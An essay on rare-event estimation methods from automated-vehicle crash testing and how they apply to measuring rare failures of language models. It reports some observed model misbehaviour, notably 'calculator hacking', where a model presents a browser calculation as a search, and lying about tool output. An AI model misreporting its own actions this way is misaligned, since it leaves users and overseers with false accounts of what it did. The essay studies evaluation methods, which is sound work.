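# Can rare-event estimation from automated-vehicle testing be applied to general-purpose AI systems?

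## How crash probabilities are estimated in simulation

Rare-event estimation is the part of statistics that deals with outcomes too uncommon to count directly. Engineers use it for serious failures that almost never happen, such as the collapse of a structure, the loss of an aircraft or the crash of an automated vehicle. They simulate the system, make dangerous conditions more common than they are in reality, and then adjust the estimate to account for the change. Testers of general-purpose AI systems, meaning language models and the agents that developers build on them, have a similar problem, because a harmful answer that appears once in a million uses will almost certainly not appear in a test of a few thousand prompts. Whether the engineers' method can help them depends on what it requires. Vehicle testing is a good case for identifying those requirements because researchers there have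 published their formulas, their traffic data and their measurements of how much testing the method saved.

Crashes are rare per mile even for human drivers. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) calculates from US data for 2013 that police recorded a crash about every 0.53 million miles and a fatal crash every 99 million. The average driver takes 38 years to drive 0.53 million miles. According to *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), a company would need hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving to measure its vehicle's safety, and a large change to the software could force it to start again. Simulation removes the danger and much of the expense, but crashes are as rare in a faithful simulator as on the road.

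### Counting crashes

Let x stand for everything about a simulated encounter that chance settles: the gap to the next car, its speed, how hard it brakes. The input distribution f(x) gives how often each such scenario occurs in real traffic. The failure event is a crash, and I(x) equals 1 if the vehicle under test crashes in scenario x and 0 if it does not. The crash probability p is the average of I(x) over real traffic:

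p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx

If the vehicle's own behaviour is partly random, its probability of crashing in scenario x replaces I(x), and the rest of the definition stays the same. Under this definition, p depends on the traffic as much as on the vehicle, so the same software has a different crash probability on an empty highway than at a busy roundabout. Any error in f directly affects the estimate of p.

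Testers can't solve the integral analytically because they don't know in advance which scenarios end in a crash. The simplest alternative is naive Monte Carlo: draw n scenarios from f, run each one, and report the fraction that crash. The estimate is correct on average, and its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)/n). For small p, the relative error is therefore about 1/√(np), so it depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of crashes. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, which takes about 10⁸ runs at p = 10⁻⁶. A vehicle that crashes a tenth as often needs ten times as many runs. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for a chosen confidence level, by which a tester needs about 384 crashes to be within 10% of the true probability with 95% confidence.

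### Sampling danger more often, then correcting for it

Importance sampling starts from a line of algebra. Take any other distribution q(x), the proposal, and multiply and divide by it inside the integral:

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) (f(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from q. A tester can therefore sample from q, where crashes may be common, and weight each crash by its importance weight w(x) = f(x)/q(x). A crash in a scenario that is a thousand times more frequent under q than in traffic counts as a thousandth of a crash. The average of these weighted counts estimates the crash probability correctly on average, provided that every crash scenario possible under f is also possible under q.

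Testers can use the identity without knowing how the vehicle works inside. But they need to be able to compute f(x) and q(x), or at least their ratio, for each scenario they draw, so even a large set of recorded traffic is not enough unless they fit a distribution to it.

The ideal proposal contains only crash scenarios, each in proportion to how often it occurs in traffic. Every run then ends in a crash and has a weight of exactly p, so a single run gives p without error. But writing down this proposal requires already knowing p, so practical methods look for one that resembles it.

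### A crash that depends on one number

Suppose a crash depends only on how abruptly the car ahead brakes, measured in standard deviations from the average. This value follows a standard normal distribution, and the vehicle crashes whenever this value exceeds 4.5. The true crash probability, p ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, can be read from a table of the normal distribution. Naive Monte Carlo needs about 29 million runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

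If the tester instead draws from a normal distribution with the same spread but centred on 4.5, half of all runs crash. The weight of a run at x is exp(10.125 − 4.5x). This is about 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ for a crash right at the threshold and ninety times smaller for a crash one standard deviation beyond it, because braking that extreme is so much rarer in traffic. The error can be calculated exactly here too. The mean square of the weighted counts is about 6.1 times p², so the relative error is √(5.1/n). Reducing it to 10% takes about 510 runs, and naive Monte Carlo needs nearly 58,000 times as many.

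Those 510 runs contain about 255 crashes with very unequal weights, and a few near the threshold dominate the sum. Effective sample size measures this inequality. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the crashes in this example it is about 84, so the 255 weighted crashes carry about as much information as 84 equally weighted ones. An effective sample size that falls towards 1 is the usual sign that a single run accounts for nearly the whole estimate.

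The warning sign does not always appear. If the vehicle in the example also crashes below −4.5, perhaps because it reacts badly when the car ahead speeds up, the true probability doubles to 6.8 × 10⁻⁶. The proposal centred on 4.5 reaches this new region about once in 10¹⁹ draws. The estimator is still unbiased, because that one draw would carry a weight above ten trillion, but no tester will ever see it. The 510 runs will return roughly 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with an apparent error of 10% and a healthy effective sample size. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, warn that a method that adapts one proposal can converge on one failure region and neglect the rest. They run many proposals at once and weight each sample against the whole mixture, which lowers this risk but does not remove it.

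The right centre is usually less obvious than in the braking example, and the cross-entropy method is a way to search for it. The tester picks a family of proposals with adjustable parameters, draws a batch of scenarios, and refits the parameters to the most dangerous few per cent of the batch, using each scenario's importance weight. The next batch comes from the refitted proposal. The method is named after its refitting criterion, which selects the member of the family closest to the ideal proposal in a standard measure of distance between distributions. In the braking example, if the tester keeps the most dangerous tenth each time and uses batches large enough for sampling noise not to matter, the centre moves from 0 to 1.8, then to 3.3, then to 4.7. The early rounds need no crashes, but the tester must be able to rank safe runs by how close they came to a crash.

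Splitting uses the same ranking of runs but does not use the weights. The number that ranks the runs is called a progress score. For vehicles, it is often the smallest distance to another car, or the shortest time to collision, during the run. Splitting writes p as the chance of passing a mild threshold, times the chance of passing a harsher one given the first, and so on up to the crash. In the braking example, with thresholds at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26, each of the first five stages has probability 0.1, the last stage, up to 4.5, has probability 0.34, and the product is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. About 28,000 runs would give a 10% error if the runs in each stage were independent. In subset simulation, a common form of splitting, they are not independent, because the tester produces new scenarios by making small random changes to ones that have already passed the threshold, so more runs are needed.

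### From one lane change to a whole trip

Vehicle researchers have extended importance sampling from encounters with three random quantities to trips with many thousands. In 2016, Zhao and colleagues studied a single manoeuvre. In 2018, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tested a complete driving system, including its cameras, on a simulated highway (*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*). In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues let the surrounding traffic respond to the vehicle throughout a trip (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*).

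| Study | Scenario | Random quantities | Traffic data | Measured gain over naive testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A slower car cuts in ahead | 3 | 403,581 lane changes in Michigan | 364 runs against 5,900 for near misses; about 2,000 to 20,000 times fewer miles |
| O'Kelly and colleagues | Six cars on 2 km of Interstate 80 in California | About 500 | NGSim, a US government set of highway videos | 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs |
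| Feng and colleagues | Highway trips of 400 m to 25 km | A manoeuvre for each surrounding car every 0.1 seconds | Two Michigan driving programmes | 940 to 2,300 times fewer runs |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues describe the encounter by the speed of the car cutting in, the gap it leaves and the time to collision, and their importance sampling changes the distributions of only the gap and the time. The vehicle under test was a model with adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake patterned on a 2011 Volvo. For near misses, which they call conflicts, importance sampling reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The reduction in miles is much larger because the simulation also skipped the driving between lane changes with a closing gap, which occurred every 7.64 miles on the road. This alone reduces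 the miles by a factor of about 170. For crashes, they report a reduction in miles by a factor of 11,700, and dividing by 170 leaves a factor of roughly 70 from importance sampling. That is still a large reduction for adjusting only two variables, and it is larger than the factor for near misses, as theory predicts for rarer events.

O'Kelly and colleagues searched a far larger space. They trained neural networks to imitate the human drivers in the NGSim videos, and treated 404 weights in the last layer of such a network as random, so that the other cars drove slightly differently in each run. Starting positions, headings and speeds were also random. They counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below a threshold, whether or not there was a crash. At the strictest threshold they compared, 100,000 naive runs gave an estimated probability of 20 in a million with a standard error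 of 14, which corresponds to two events. The same number of runs from the learned proposal gave 19.8 in a million with a standard error of 8.9, and a naive baseline of 1.3 million runs gave 12.4 with a standard error of 3.1. At the loosest threshold, the learned proposal had no advantage.

The comparison leaves out the runs used to find the proposal, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs each. Simulations of the camera-based system ran about 15 times slower, so the search for its proposal used only 20 rounds of 1,000. That proposal still produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as naive sampling.

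The gain is modest because a scenario's weight is a product with one factor for each altered parameter, and the spread of such a product grows very quickly with the number of factors. Shifting 400 independent normal parameters that have no bearing on the crash by a fifth of a standard deviation each would barely change any one of them, but it would multiply the mean square of the weights by e¹⁶, or about nine million, and reduce the effective sample size accordingly. O'Kelly and colleagues avoided this by allowing the proposal to move the average of each network weight by at most 0.01. This limit kept the arithmetic stable and the simulated drivers plausible, but it also kept the proposal close to ordinary traffic, where accidents are rare.

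Feng and colleagues had to multiply even more ratios. Each surrounding car in their simulator chooses among 33 manoeuvres ten times a second, so it makes about 9,000 choices on a 25 km trip at highway speed. The trip's importance weight is the product of the ratios for all the choices by all these cars. Feng and colleagues kept almost every ratio equal to 1 by having the surrounding cars follow the fitted distribution except at critical moments, when the one car most likely to be involved in a crash becomes more likely to make a dangerous move. A neural network sets the size of that increase. Because crashes are too rare to train such a network in the ordinary way, they removed the uncritical moments from its training data, which made up over 99% of the time steps in the highway experiments. The word "dense" in the paper's title refers to this step.

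On 400-metre trips along a two-lane highway, naive Monte Carlo needed 190 million runs to bring the half-width of the confidence interval down to 30% of the estimate. The trained traffic needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer, and on 25 km trips it needed about 940 times fewer. These counts exclude the training, which ran on 500 processor cores, but Feng and colleagues reused the trained traffic on a second vehicle model without retraining and again needed about a thousand times fewer runs. As a check, they also ran naive Monte Carlo 234 million times and found 1.58 crashes per ten million runs, or about 37 crashes. The weighted estimate agreed with this rate within its precision.

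In one experiment, the network learned only from traffic that it was directing itself, and the resulting estimate was too low. Feng and colleagues attribute the error to crashes missing from the training data. If the network's current policy avoids a dangerous move, no training run contains the crash that would follow, so training doesn't make the policy more likely to choose that move. This is the same problem as the second crash region in the braking example, but here the search for a proposal causes it. They corrected the error by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging policy that attempted a dangerous move 1% of the time at critical moments.

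For a real car on two test tracks with virtual traffic around it, the method reduced the number of tests needed by a reported factor of around 100,000. It took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, where naive testing would have taken more than 20 million. The demonstration used simplified traffic models, so this factor does not apply to the simulations, which had fuller traffic.

### Practice in 2026

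The approach has since moved towards third-party testing of complete driving systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose a two-part test that needs no access to the vehicle's software. One part resembles a driving test, with set manoeuvres. The other estimates a crash rate by importance sampling. At each moment, the simulator scores every possible move of every nearby car by multiplying how often human drivers make that move by the chance that it leads to a crash. The car with the highest total score becomes the adversary, and the simulator makes its dangerous moves more frequent. Because the testers do not know how the vehicle under test will react, they estimate the chance of a crash using a model of human drivers in its place. If the model matches the vehicle poorly, the sampling is less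 efficient, but the importance weights keep the estimate unbiased as long as every possible crash can still be sampled.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applied the examination to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of an Ann Arbor test site with signalised intersections and three roundabouts. About 3,500 laps, which took some 936 hours of computing, gave 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, around a thousand times the human rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶. The laps also exposed an unexpected fault, which the developers fixed. If another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, the vehicle tried to replan its path and got stuck.

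The result is a less demanding test of the method than it looks, because a crash every 330 miles is not a rare event. Naive simulation could measure that rate to within 10% in about 33,000 miles. Liu and colleagues do not state a speed-up for this test. Measuring the crash rate of a vehicle as safe as a human driver to the same precision would take 33 million miles, so importance sampling needs to be tested on vehicles that safe.

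Finding failures is also a different task from estimating their probability. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck by adding errors to its view of a nearby vehicle. Naive Monte Carlo produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for causing collisions, produced them in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a generative model trained on the most dangerous error patterns did so in 3.1% of 300. Neither percentage is a crash probability, because both methods favor dangerous errors. The collisions from reinforcement learning were also far less likely under the assumed sensor errors than those from the generative model. Warner and colleagues set the error distribution as an upper limit on the errors that a sensor meeting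 its specification should make, rather than fitting it to real sensors. This suits a search for weaknesses, but a crash probability calculated from it would apply to the specification, not to any particular truck. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) similarly criticizes work in the field that reports failure rates with no statistical evidence that they reflect what happens on the road.

Estimating a crash probability this way requires six things. The first is an input distribution that engineers can evaluate as well as sample, and the second is a set of scenarios small or orderly enough to search. The third is a proposal distribution that reaches every important kind of crash without making the importance weights vary too widely. The fourth is a test that determines whether each run ended in failure, with a progress score for the runs that ended safely. The fifth is a simulator in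 which the vehicle behaves as it would on the road, and the sixth is a check against reality, such as the crash records that Liu and colleagues used to calibrate their simulated drivers. Vehicle researchers had most of these from the start because they had recorded traffic, physics, and a failure that anyone can recognise. Testers of language models have to find or build a counterpart for each.

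## What language models have in place of a traffic distribution

Vehicle engineers obtain the input distribution f(x) by fitting a formula to recorded driving. The lane-change study by Zhao and colleagues shows the procedure at its simplest. From their 403,581 recorded lane changes, they kept the 173,692 in which the gap was closing. They used the speed v of the car cutting in as recorded, but replaced the distance to it and the time to collision by their reciprocals, r and t. Small distances and short times are the dangerous ones, so taking reciprocals moves the danger into the upper tail, where statisticians have many standard formulas to choose from. A software package compared 17 of them. Zhao and colleagues chose a Pareto distribution for r and an exponential distribution for t. Speed had little effect on distance, and distance had little effect on time to collision, so the whole distribution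 became a product:

f(v, r, t) = f(v) · f(r) · f(t | v)

Anyone can compute this for any lane change, including one more dangerous than any in the recordings. Importance sampling requires that, but the result can be inaccurate for dangerous lane changes, because the formula is fitted almost entirely to ordinary driving and crashes depend on the tail. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, measured how large the error can be with a common choice, the normal distribution. They trained a neural network to predict each vehicle's next acceleration and the likely spread around it, then compared the predictions with the real accelerations. Deviations of more than five predicted standard deviations were about 71,000 times as common as a normal distribution implies. When they simulated human drivers with normally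 distributed deviations, no car crashed in 35.3 million miles, whereas real drivers would have had about 70 crashes over that distance. With a heavy-tailed formula, the simulated rate was 3.1 crashes per million miles, close to the real rate of about 2.

The network probably predicted too narrow a spread, which may explain part of that gap. A standard normal distribution puts 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ of its probability beyond five standard deviations, and 71,000 times that is about 4% of all observations. Extreme manoeuvres are not that common. The heavy-tailed formula needs only one or two parameters and fitted data from the United States, Europe and China, but the parameter values varied considerably between sites.

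Liu and colleagues correct the tail with crash records. At each moment, a driver in their simulation has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Research on the causes of crashes attributes 41% to failures of recognition, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleep. Liu and colleagues adjust the frequency of each kind of error until the simulated crashes resemble the recorded ones. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records. Since they tuned the simulation to crash records, this agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

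These methods work partly because a few numbers describe most driving encounters. Drivers also behave much the same from year to year, and they do not change their habits when a company updates its software. Above all, the drivers in these models cause crashes by accident, not by trying repeatedly to make the vehicle crash.

Unlike vehicle testers, testers of language models have no formula for the probability of a prompt. A prompt can run to thousands of words, a model's uses change with the product, and some users want the model to fail. Testers instead use logged conversations, generated scenarios, assumed mixtures of users or artificial distributions, and the resulting numbers are probabilities of quite different things.

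### Replaying logged conversations

A developer's own log of conversations is the closest counterpart to recorded traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses its log to forecast the behaviour of a new model. OpenAI picks a user's message at random from recent conversations with the current model, deletes everything after it, and has the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking, acting as a judge, checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the output of a tool. The method is naive Monte Carlo with the log in place of f(x), so the forecast rate of each misbehaviour after release is the fraction of replies that show it.

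The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, drawn only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business customers, API traffic, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The forecast is therefore the probability that the judge will find misbehaviour in the next reply to a random message from this subset of ChatGPT's recent traffic.

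Across 60 forecasts for three releases, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. The rates ran from about one to more than 300 per 100,000 replies, so a forecaster who knew only which misbehaviours were common would also have achieved a high correlation. A harder test is whether the forecasts beat the assumption that the new model will behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts were closer than the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better. They were more useful where behaviour had changed, and were closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate moved by a factor of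 at least 1.5.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test system and the real one. With a perfect test system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by using the previous model's conversations. Old conversations are therefore a good substitute for new ones between consecutive versions of one chat product. Recent conversations are better, because misbehaviour rates typically varied more between weeks of a single release than between one release and the next, although changes to the model's standing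 instructions may explain some of that variation.

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one failure on average, and none 37% of the time. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Measuring its rate to within 10% would take about a billion conversations, unless testers extrapolate from more common failures.

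Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for it. Testers could do this without a formula for f(x). Each conversation in a log of N has probability 1/N, so if a classifier selects some more often, testers would know the importance weights exactly. This would save many runs of the new model, but it would not add missing requests to the log, and a kind of request that users make once in a billion messages is probably missing from a log of ten million. Each logged prompt also has many paraphrases, whose query risk may differ.

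### Generated scenarios

Testers without a log often ask a language model to write the test cases. Bloom, a 2025 tool that does this, measures how often and how severely a chosen behaviour appears across generated scenarios, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). The result is the probability of failure in a scenario written by that generator under those instructions. Asking the generator for subtler or more hostile scenarios will change the result, even if the model under test stays the same.

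Simulated runs may not need to match production exactly if the purpose is to catch mistakes. The digital bank Nubank uses them to screen its customer-service agents before customers use them, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) says the value of this screening lies in guiding development decisions rather than in "perfectly reproducing production". The bank's teams can run a batch of 100 in under ten minutes, and the screening has caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. But such a batch is a very weak measure of rare failures, because 100 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

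One advantage of generated prompts over a log is that testers can calculate a prompt's exact probability if a single open-weight model, one whose internals are public, wrote it in one pass. They multiply the probabilities the model gave to each successive word. They can then compute importance weights even for prompts that nobody has typed. The resulting estimate can be very precise, but it applies to the generator's prompts, not to those of real users.

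### A declared mixture of users

A log or a generator usually mixes ordinary users with people who are trying to make the model fail. Testers can separate the two and state the proportions as an assumption. If a share s of prompts is adversarial, and benign and adversarial prompts fail with probabilities p_b and p_a, then

p = (1 − s) · p_b + s · p_a

Suppose one benign prompt in a billion produces a failure and one adversarial prompt in a hundred does, so p_b = 10⁻⁹ and p_a = 10⁻². I invented these figures to show what the total depends on.

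| Adversarial share s | Overall failure probability | Part due to adversarial prompts | Failures per billion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0% | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 50% | 2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 91% | 11 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.99% | about 10,000 |

Once more than one prompt in ten million is adversarial, adversarial prompts cause most of the failures. At a share of one in a million, making the model ten times safer for ordinary users would reduce the total failure rate only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.01 × 10⁻⁸. Yet testers need rare-event methods only for p_b, the failure rate for ordinary users. They can measure p_a, the failure rate on adversarial prompts, to within 10% with about 10,000 standard test runs if they have a representative set of attacks.

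The answer then depends mostly on s, which nobody has measured well because logs do not record intent. A question about poisons may come from a nurse, a novelist or someone planning a murder, and a competent attacker will try to sound like a nurse or a novelist. The share also differs between products, and it can jump when someone publishes a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

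A probability per prompt can also make the model seem harder to attack than it is. If each of an attacker's prompts independently has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. Reporting p_b and p_a separately and letting readers supply their own value of s would be more informative than reporting a single combined figure. The combined figure applies only to the assumed population of users, and changing that assumption can change the figure a thousandfold.

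### RARETRAP: a distribution built for convenience

Eshra and colleagues do not try to represent real use at all. Their method, RARETRAP, constructs a distribution over prompts that has the mathematical properties vehicle engineers rely on. It uses the fact that language models break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a long list of numbers called an embedding. RARETRAP takes its embeddings from a second model, the surrogate, which can be small and need not be related to the model under test. It generates and tests a prompt as follows:

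1. Draw 200 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. Call the list z.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, compute a point e = μ + C^½QRz in the surrogate's embedding space. Here μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's embeddings, Q maps the 200 numbers into the larger space, and R is a rotation that differs from position to position. Q and the rotations are random, but the program draws them once and then keeps them fixed.
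3. Replace each point with the nearest token and join the 40 tokens into a text.
4. Send the text to the model under test and score its response.

The paper studies two failure events that waste computing power. In over-generation, the response reaches 20,000 tokens. In degenerate repetition, it consists almost entirely of repeated phrases. The progress score is the response's length or its degree of repetition.

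This construction lets testers search for failures among 200 well-behaved numbers instead of texts, and small changes to the numbers leave many of the tokens unchanged. RARETRAP can therefore use subset simulation, which *SCARCE* (2026) also draws on, almost as an engineer would. It tests 1,000 prompts, keeps the highest-scoring tenth, and sets the lowest score among them as a threshold. It then randomly changes the kept prompts to produce 900 more that score at least that high, and repeats the process. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. The probability of reaching the threshold at each of these three stages was 0.1. In the last group, 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated failure probability is 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate took 3,700 runs, in which naive Monte Carlo would have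 found about one failure.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the probability of over-generation among the open-weight models ranged from 0.0013 for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 1.0 for Phi-4-reasoning, which ran past the limit on every prompt. In the four cases where they checked the method against naive Monte Carlo, the averages agreed within the margin of error. But most of these failures were not very rare. In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, the first 200 prompts contained so many failures that subset simulation was unnecessary, and the smallest estimate across all 40 was 4.1 × 10⁻⁴. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only in the range they checked, so the method remains unproven for failures as rare as one in a million, where testers would need it most.

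The prompts are unreadable strings of characters from several scripts, with no clear request in them. Models often identified the prompts as unclear, and some wrote that they should ask for clarification, but then continued for thousands of tokens. The estimate is therefore the probability that a random string constructed this way will make the model over-generate. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often the failures occur in deployment. This warning is needed because the estimate depends on the choice of surrogate. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated probability of over-generation was 0.545 when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.0093 with Qwen3-0.6B, a 59-fold difference for the same model and failure event.

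### What logs cannot supply

Among these substitutes, only logs contain real user requests, but those requests were made to an earlier model. Williams and colleagues list several reasons why requests in the coming months may differ from those in the past few, including new applications, new connections to other software, world events and the seasons. They tested their method on consecutive models in one series and warn against taking the results as evidence that it would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

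Some shifts are easy to correct. If a developer expects legal questions to double, it can double their weight in its log. But reweighting works only for conversations that the log contains, and a log of past use contains none of the tasks that only the new model can do. For example, if earlier models could only answer questions, the log won't include a week of unsupervised work on a company's accounts. The log therefore has the least data on the uses where the new model differs most from the old one. Williams and colleagues accept that oversampling would not solve this problem.

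Vehicle engineers rarely face this problem in this form. Before an automated taxi service opens in a new city, they can record the traffic there, because people already drive in it. Developers can't record how people use a new language model beforehand, because that use begins only once people have the model.

Another difficulty is that attackers adapt to the defence. A log contains attacks on the previous model, and the developer has probably trained the new model to resist them. When testers replay those attacks, most will fail and p_a will look low. After release, attackers look for new methods, and the ones that work spread. In the mixture example, suppose that a new jailbreak works half the time and that its popularity raises the adversarial share from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The overall failure probability rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, more than four thousand times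 higher, although the model has not changed. Testers could not have predicted this increase by replaying old conversations, however many they had.

Attackers also adapt within a conversation. OpenAI's method regenerates only one reply, so it doesn't capture how a user would have responded to the new model's answer. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. That is reassuring about ordinary traffic, but it is little evidence about a user who rewords a refused request until it works.

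### Comparing models on a fixed distribution

Supporters of artificial distributions can reply that absolute probabilities are not always necessary. If a developer only wants to know which of two models is safer, it can test both on the same prompts, even if they are unrealistic. Eshra and colleagues defend RARETRAP partly on this ground. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) makes a similar case for vehicles. It measures the volume of the space of scenarios in which a vehicle gets into danger, ignoring how often each scenario occurs, and argues that for highly automated vehicles this gives approximately the same comparisons as crash rates.

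The reply is correct only if every prompt that makes model A fail also makes model B fail. A is then at least as safe as B under any distribution of prompts, realistic or not. But if each model fails on some prompts that the other handles well, the ranking depends on which prompts are common, and the choice of distribution can put either model ahead. Two good automated vehicles may well come close to the first case, since both have most trouble when gaps are short and closing fast. There is less reason to expect this of language models, whose developers train them on different data and against different attacks.

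In RARETRAP, Eshra and colleagues ran two recent models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, with the same two surrogates. Qwen was more prone to over-generation and Nemotron to repetition with both surrogates, but the size of the difference was much less consistent. Nemotron's repetition rate was 1.2 times Qwen's with one surrogate and seven times with the other. Prompt length also affected the estimates. For Qwen3-14B, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, increasing the length from 20 tokens to 80 reduced the estimated probability of over-generation from 0.010 to 0.00086. Several of the open-weight models differ from one another by less than that, so their order might change with the settings.

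The comparison between the two commercial models is harder to interpret. Given the same prompts, GPT-5.4 ran past 20,000 tokens 39 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Sonnet. If the blocked prompts were as likely as the rest to cause over-generation, the filter accounts for a factor of about 3.7, and a tenfold difference remains. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings, which affects response length.

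Better evidence comes from OpenAI, which can check such comparisons against what happened after release. The safety reports it publishes with new models, called system cards, include results on "challenging prompts", real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues asked whether changes in these results from one model to the next matched changes in the failure rate in actual use. In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, results on the challenging prompts changed in the same direction in seven, while results on replayed ordinary conversations did so in 12. In three of the six misses, the challenging prompts showed no difference because neither model failed on any of them. In the other three, the results changed in the opposite direction from the actual rate. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, failures on the prompts about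 violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the actual rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older models from 2023 and 2024. The prompts are natural but out of date. Using them, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

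## Searching a space of prompts instead of a few scenario parameters

Even if testers have settled on an input distribution and can compute the probability of any prompt, they still have to find the prompts that make the model fail. This search is much easier for vehicle testers. Zhao and colleagues described a lane change by three numbers, and shortening the gap a little usually makes the encounter a little more dangerous, so a tester who finds a near miss knows which way to change the numbers to find a crash. Prompts have no natural order to guide the search in this way, and a vocabulary of 48,000 tokens, small by current standards, allows more than 10¹⁴⁰ prompts of 30 tokens.

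The lack of order among prompts matters more than their number. No token lies halfway between "process" and "person", and swapping one for the other turns "How do I kill a process?" from a routine computing question into a request that a model should refuse, while rewriting a whole paragraph may change nothing. The number of words that differ between two prompts is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will treat them alike. The prompts that cause one kind of failure may also be scattered across unrelated topics, languages and formats. RARETRAP avoids these difficulties, but its prompts are unreadable.

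### Prompts with a few blanks

Readable prompts keep some of the structure of a traffic scenario if only a few words vary. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took nine school arithmetic problems from the standard benchmark GSM8K and replaced names, objects and numbers with blanks. Filling the blanks gave about 100,000 equally likely versions of each problem. A failure was a wrong majority vote across several of the model's answers to the same version.

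Errors clustered on a few values. In one problem, the model has to work out how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. When OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, at low reasoning effort, got this problem wrong, the blue fraction was 2/7 about 82% of the time. In one example, it calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got another problem wrong, an area was 35 in 81% of cases, and the model repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43.

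This clustering suits the cross-entropy method. Kim and colleagues gave each blank its own table of probabilities, drew a batch of versions, and shifted the tables towards the values that appeared in wrong answers. After ten rounds, they mixed some of the original distribution back into the proposal. A 10% share of the original prevents any importance weight from exceeding 10. The gain was largest for Gemini on the problem with the area, where naive Monte Carlo needed 156 times as many runs to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. For every other pairing of model and problem, the gain was less than 20-fold, and some showed no gain.

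The best result also depended on the number of answers per vote, with a gain of 156 for 16 answers but 1.06 for four. Voting removes random slips and leaves the errors that a model makes consistently, which are the only ones a proposal over prompts can learn to target. Someone who asks the model each question once would encounter both random and consistent errors.

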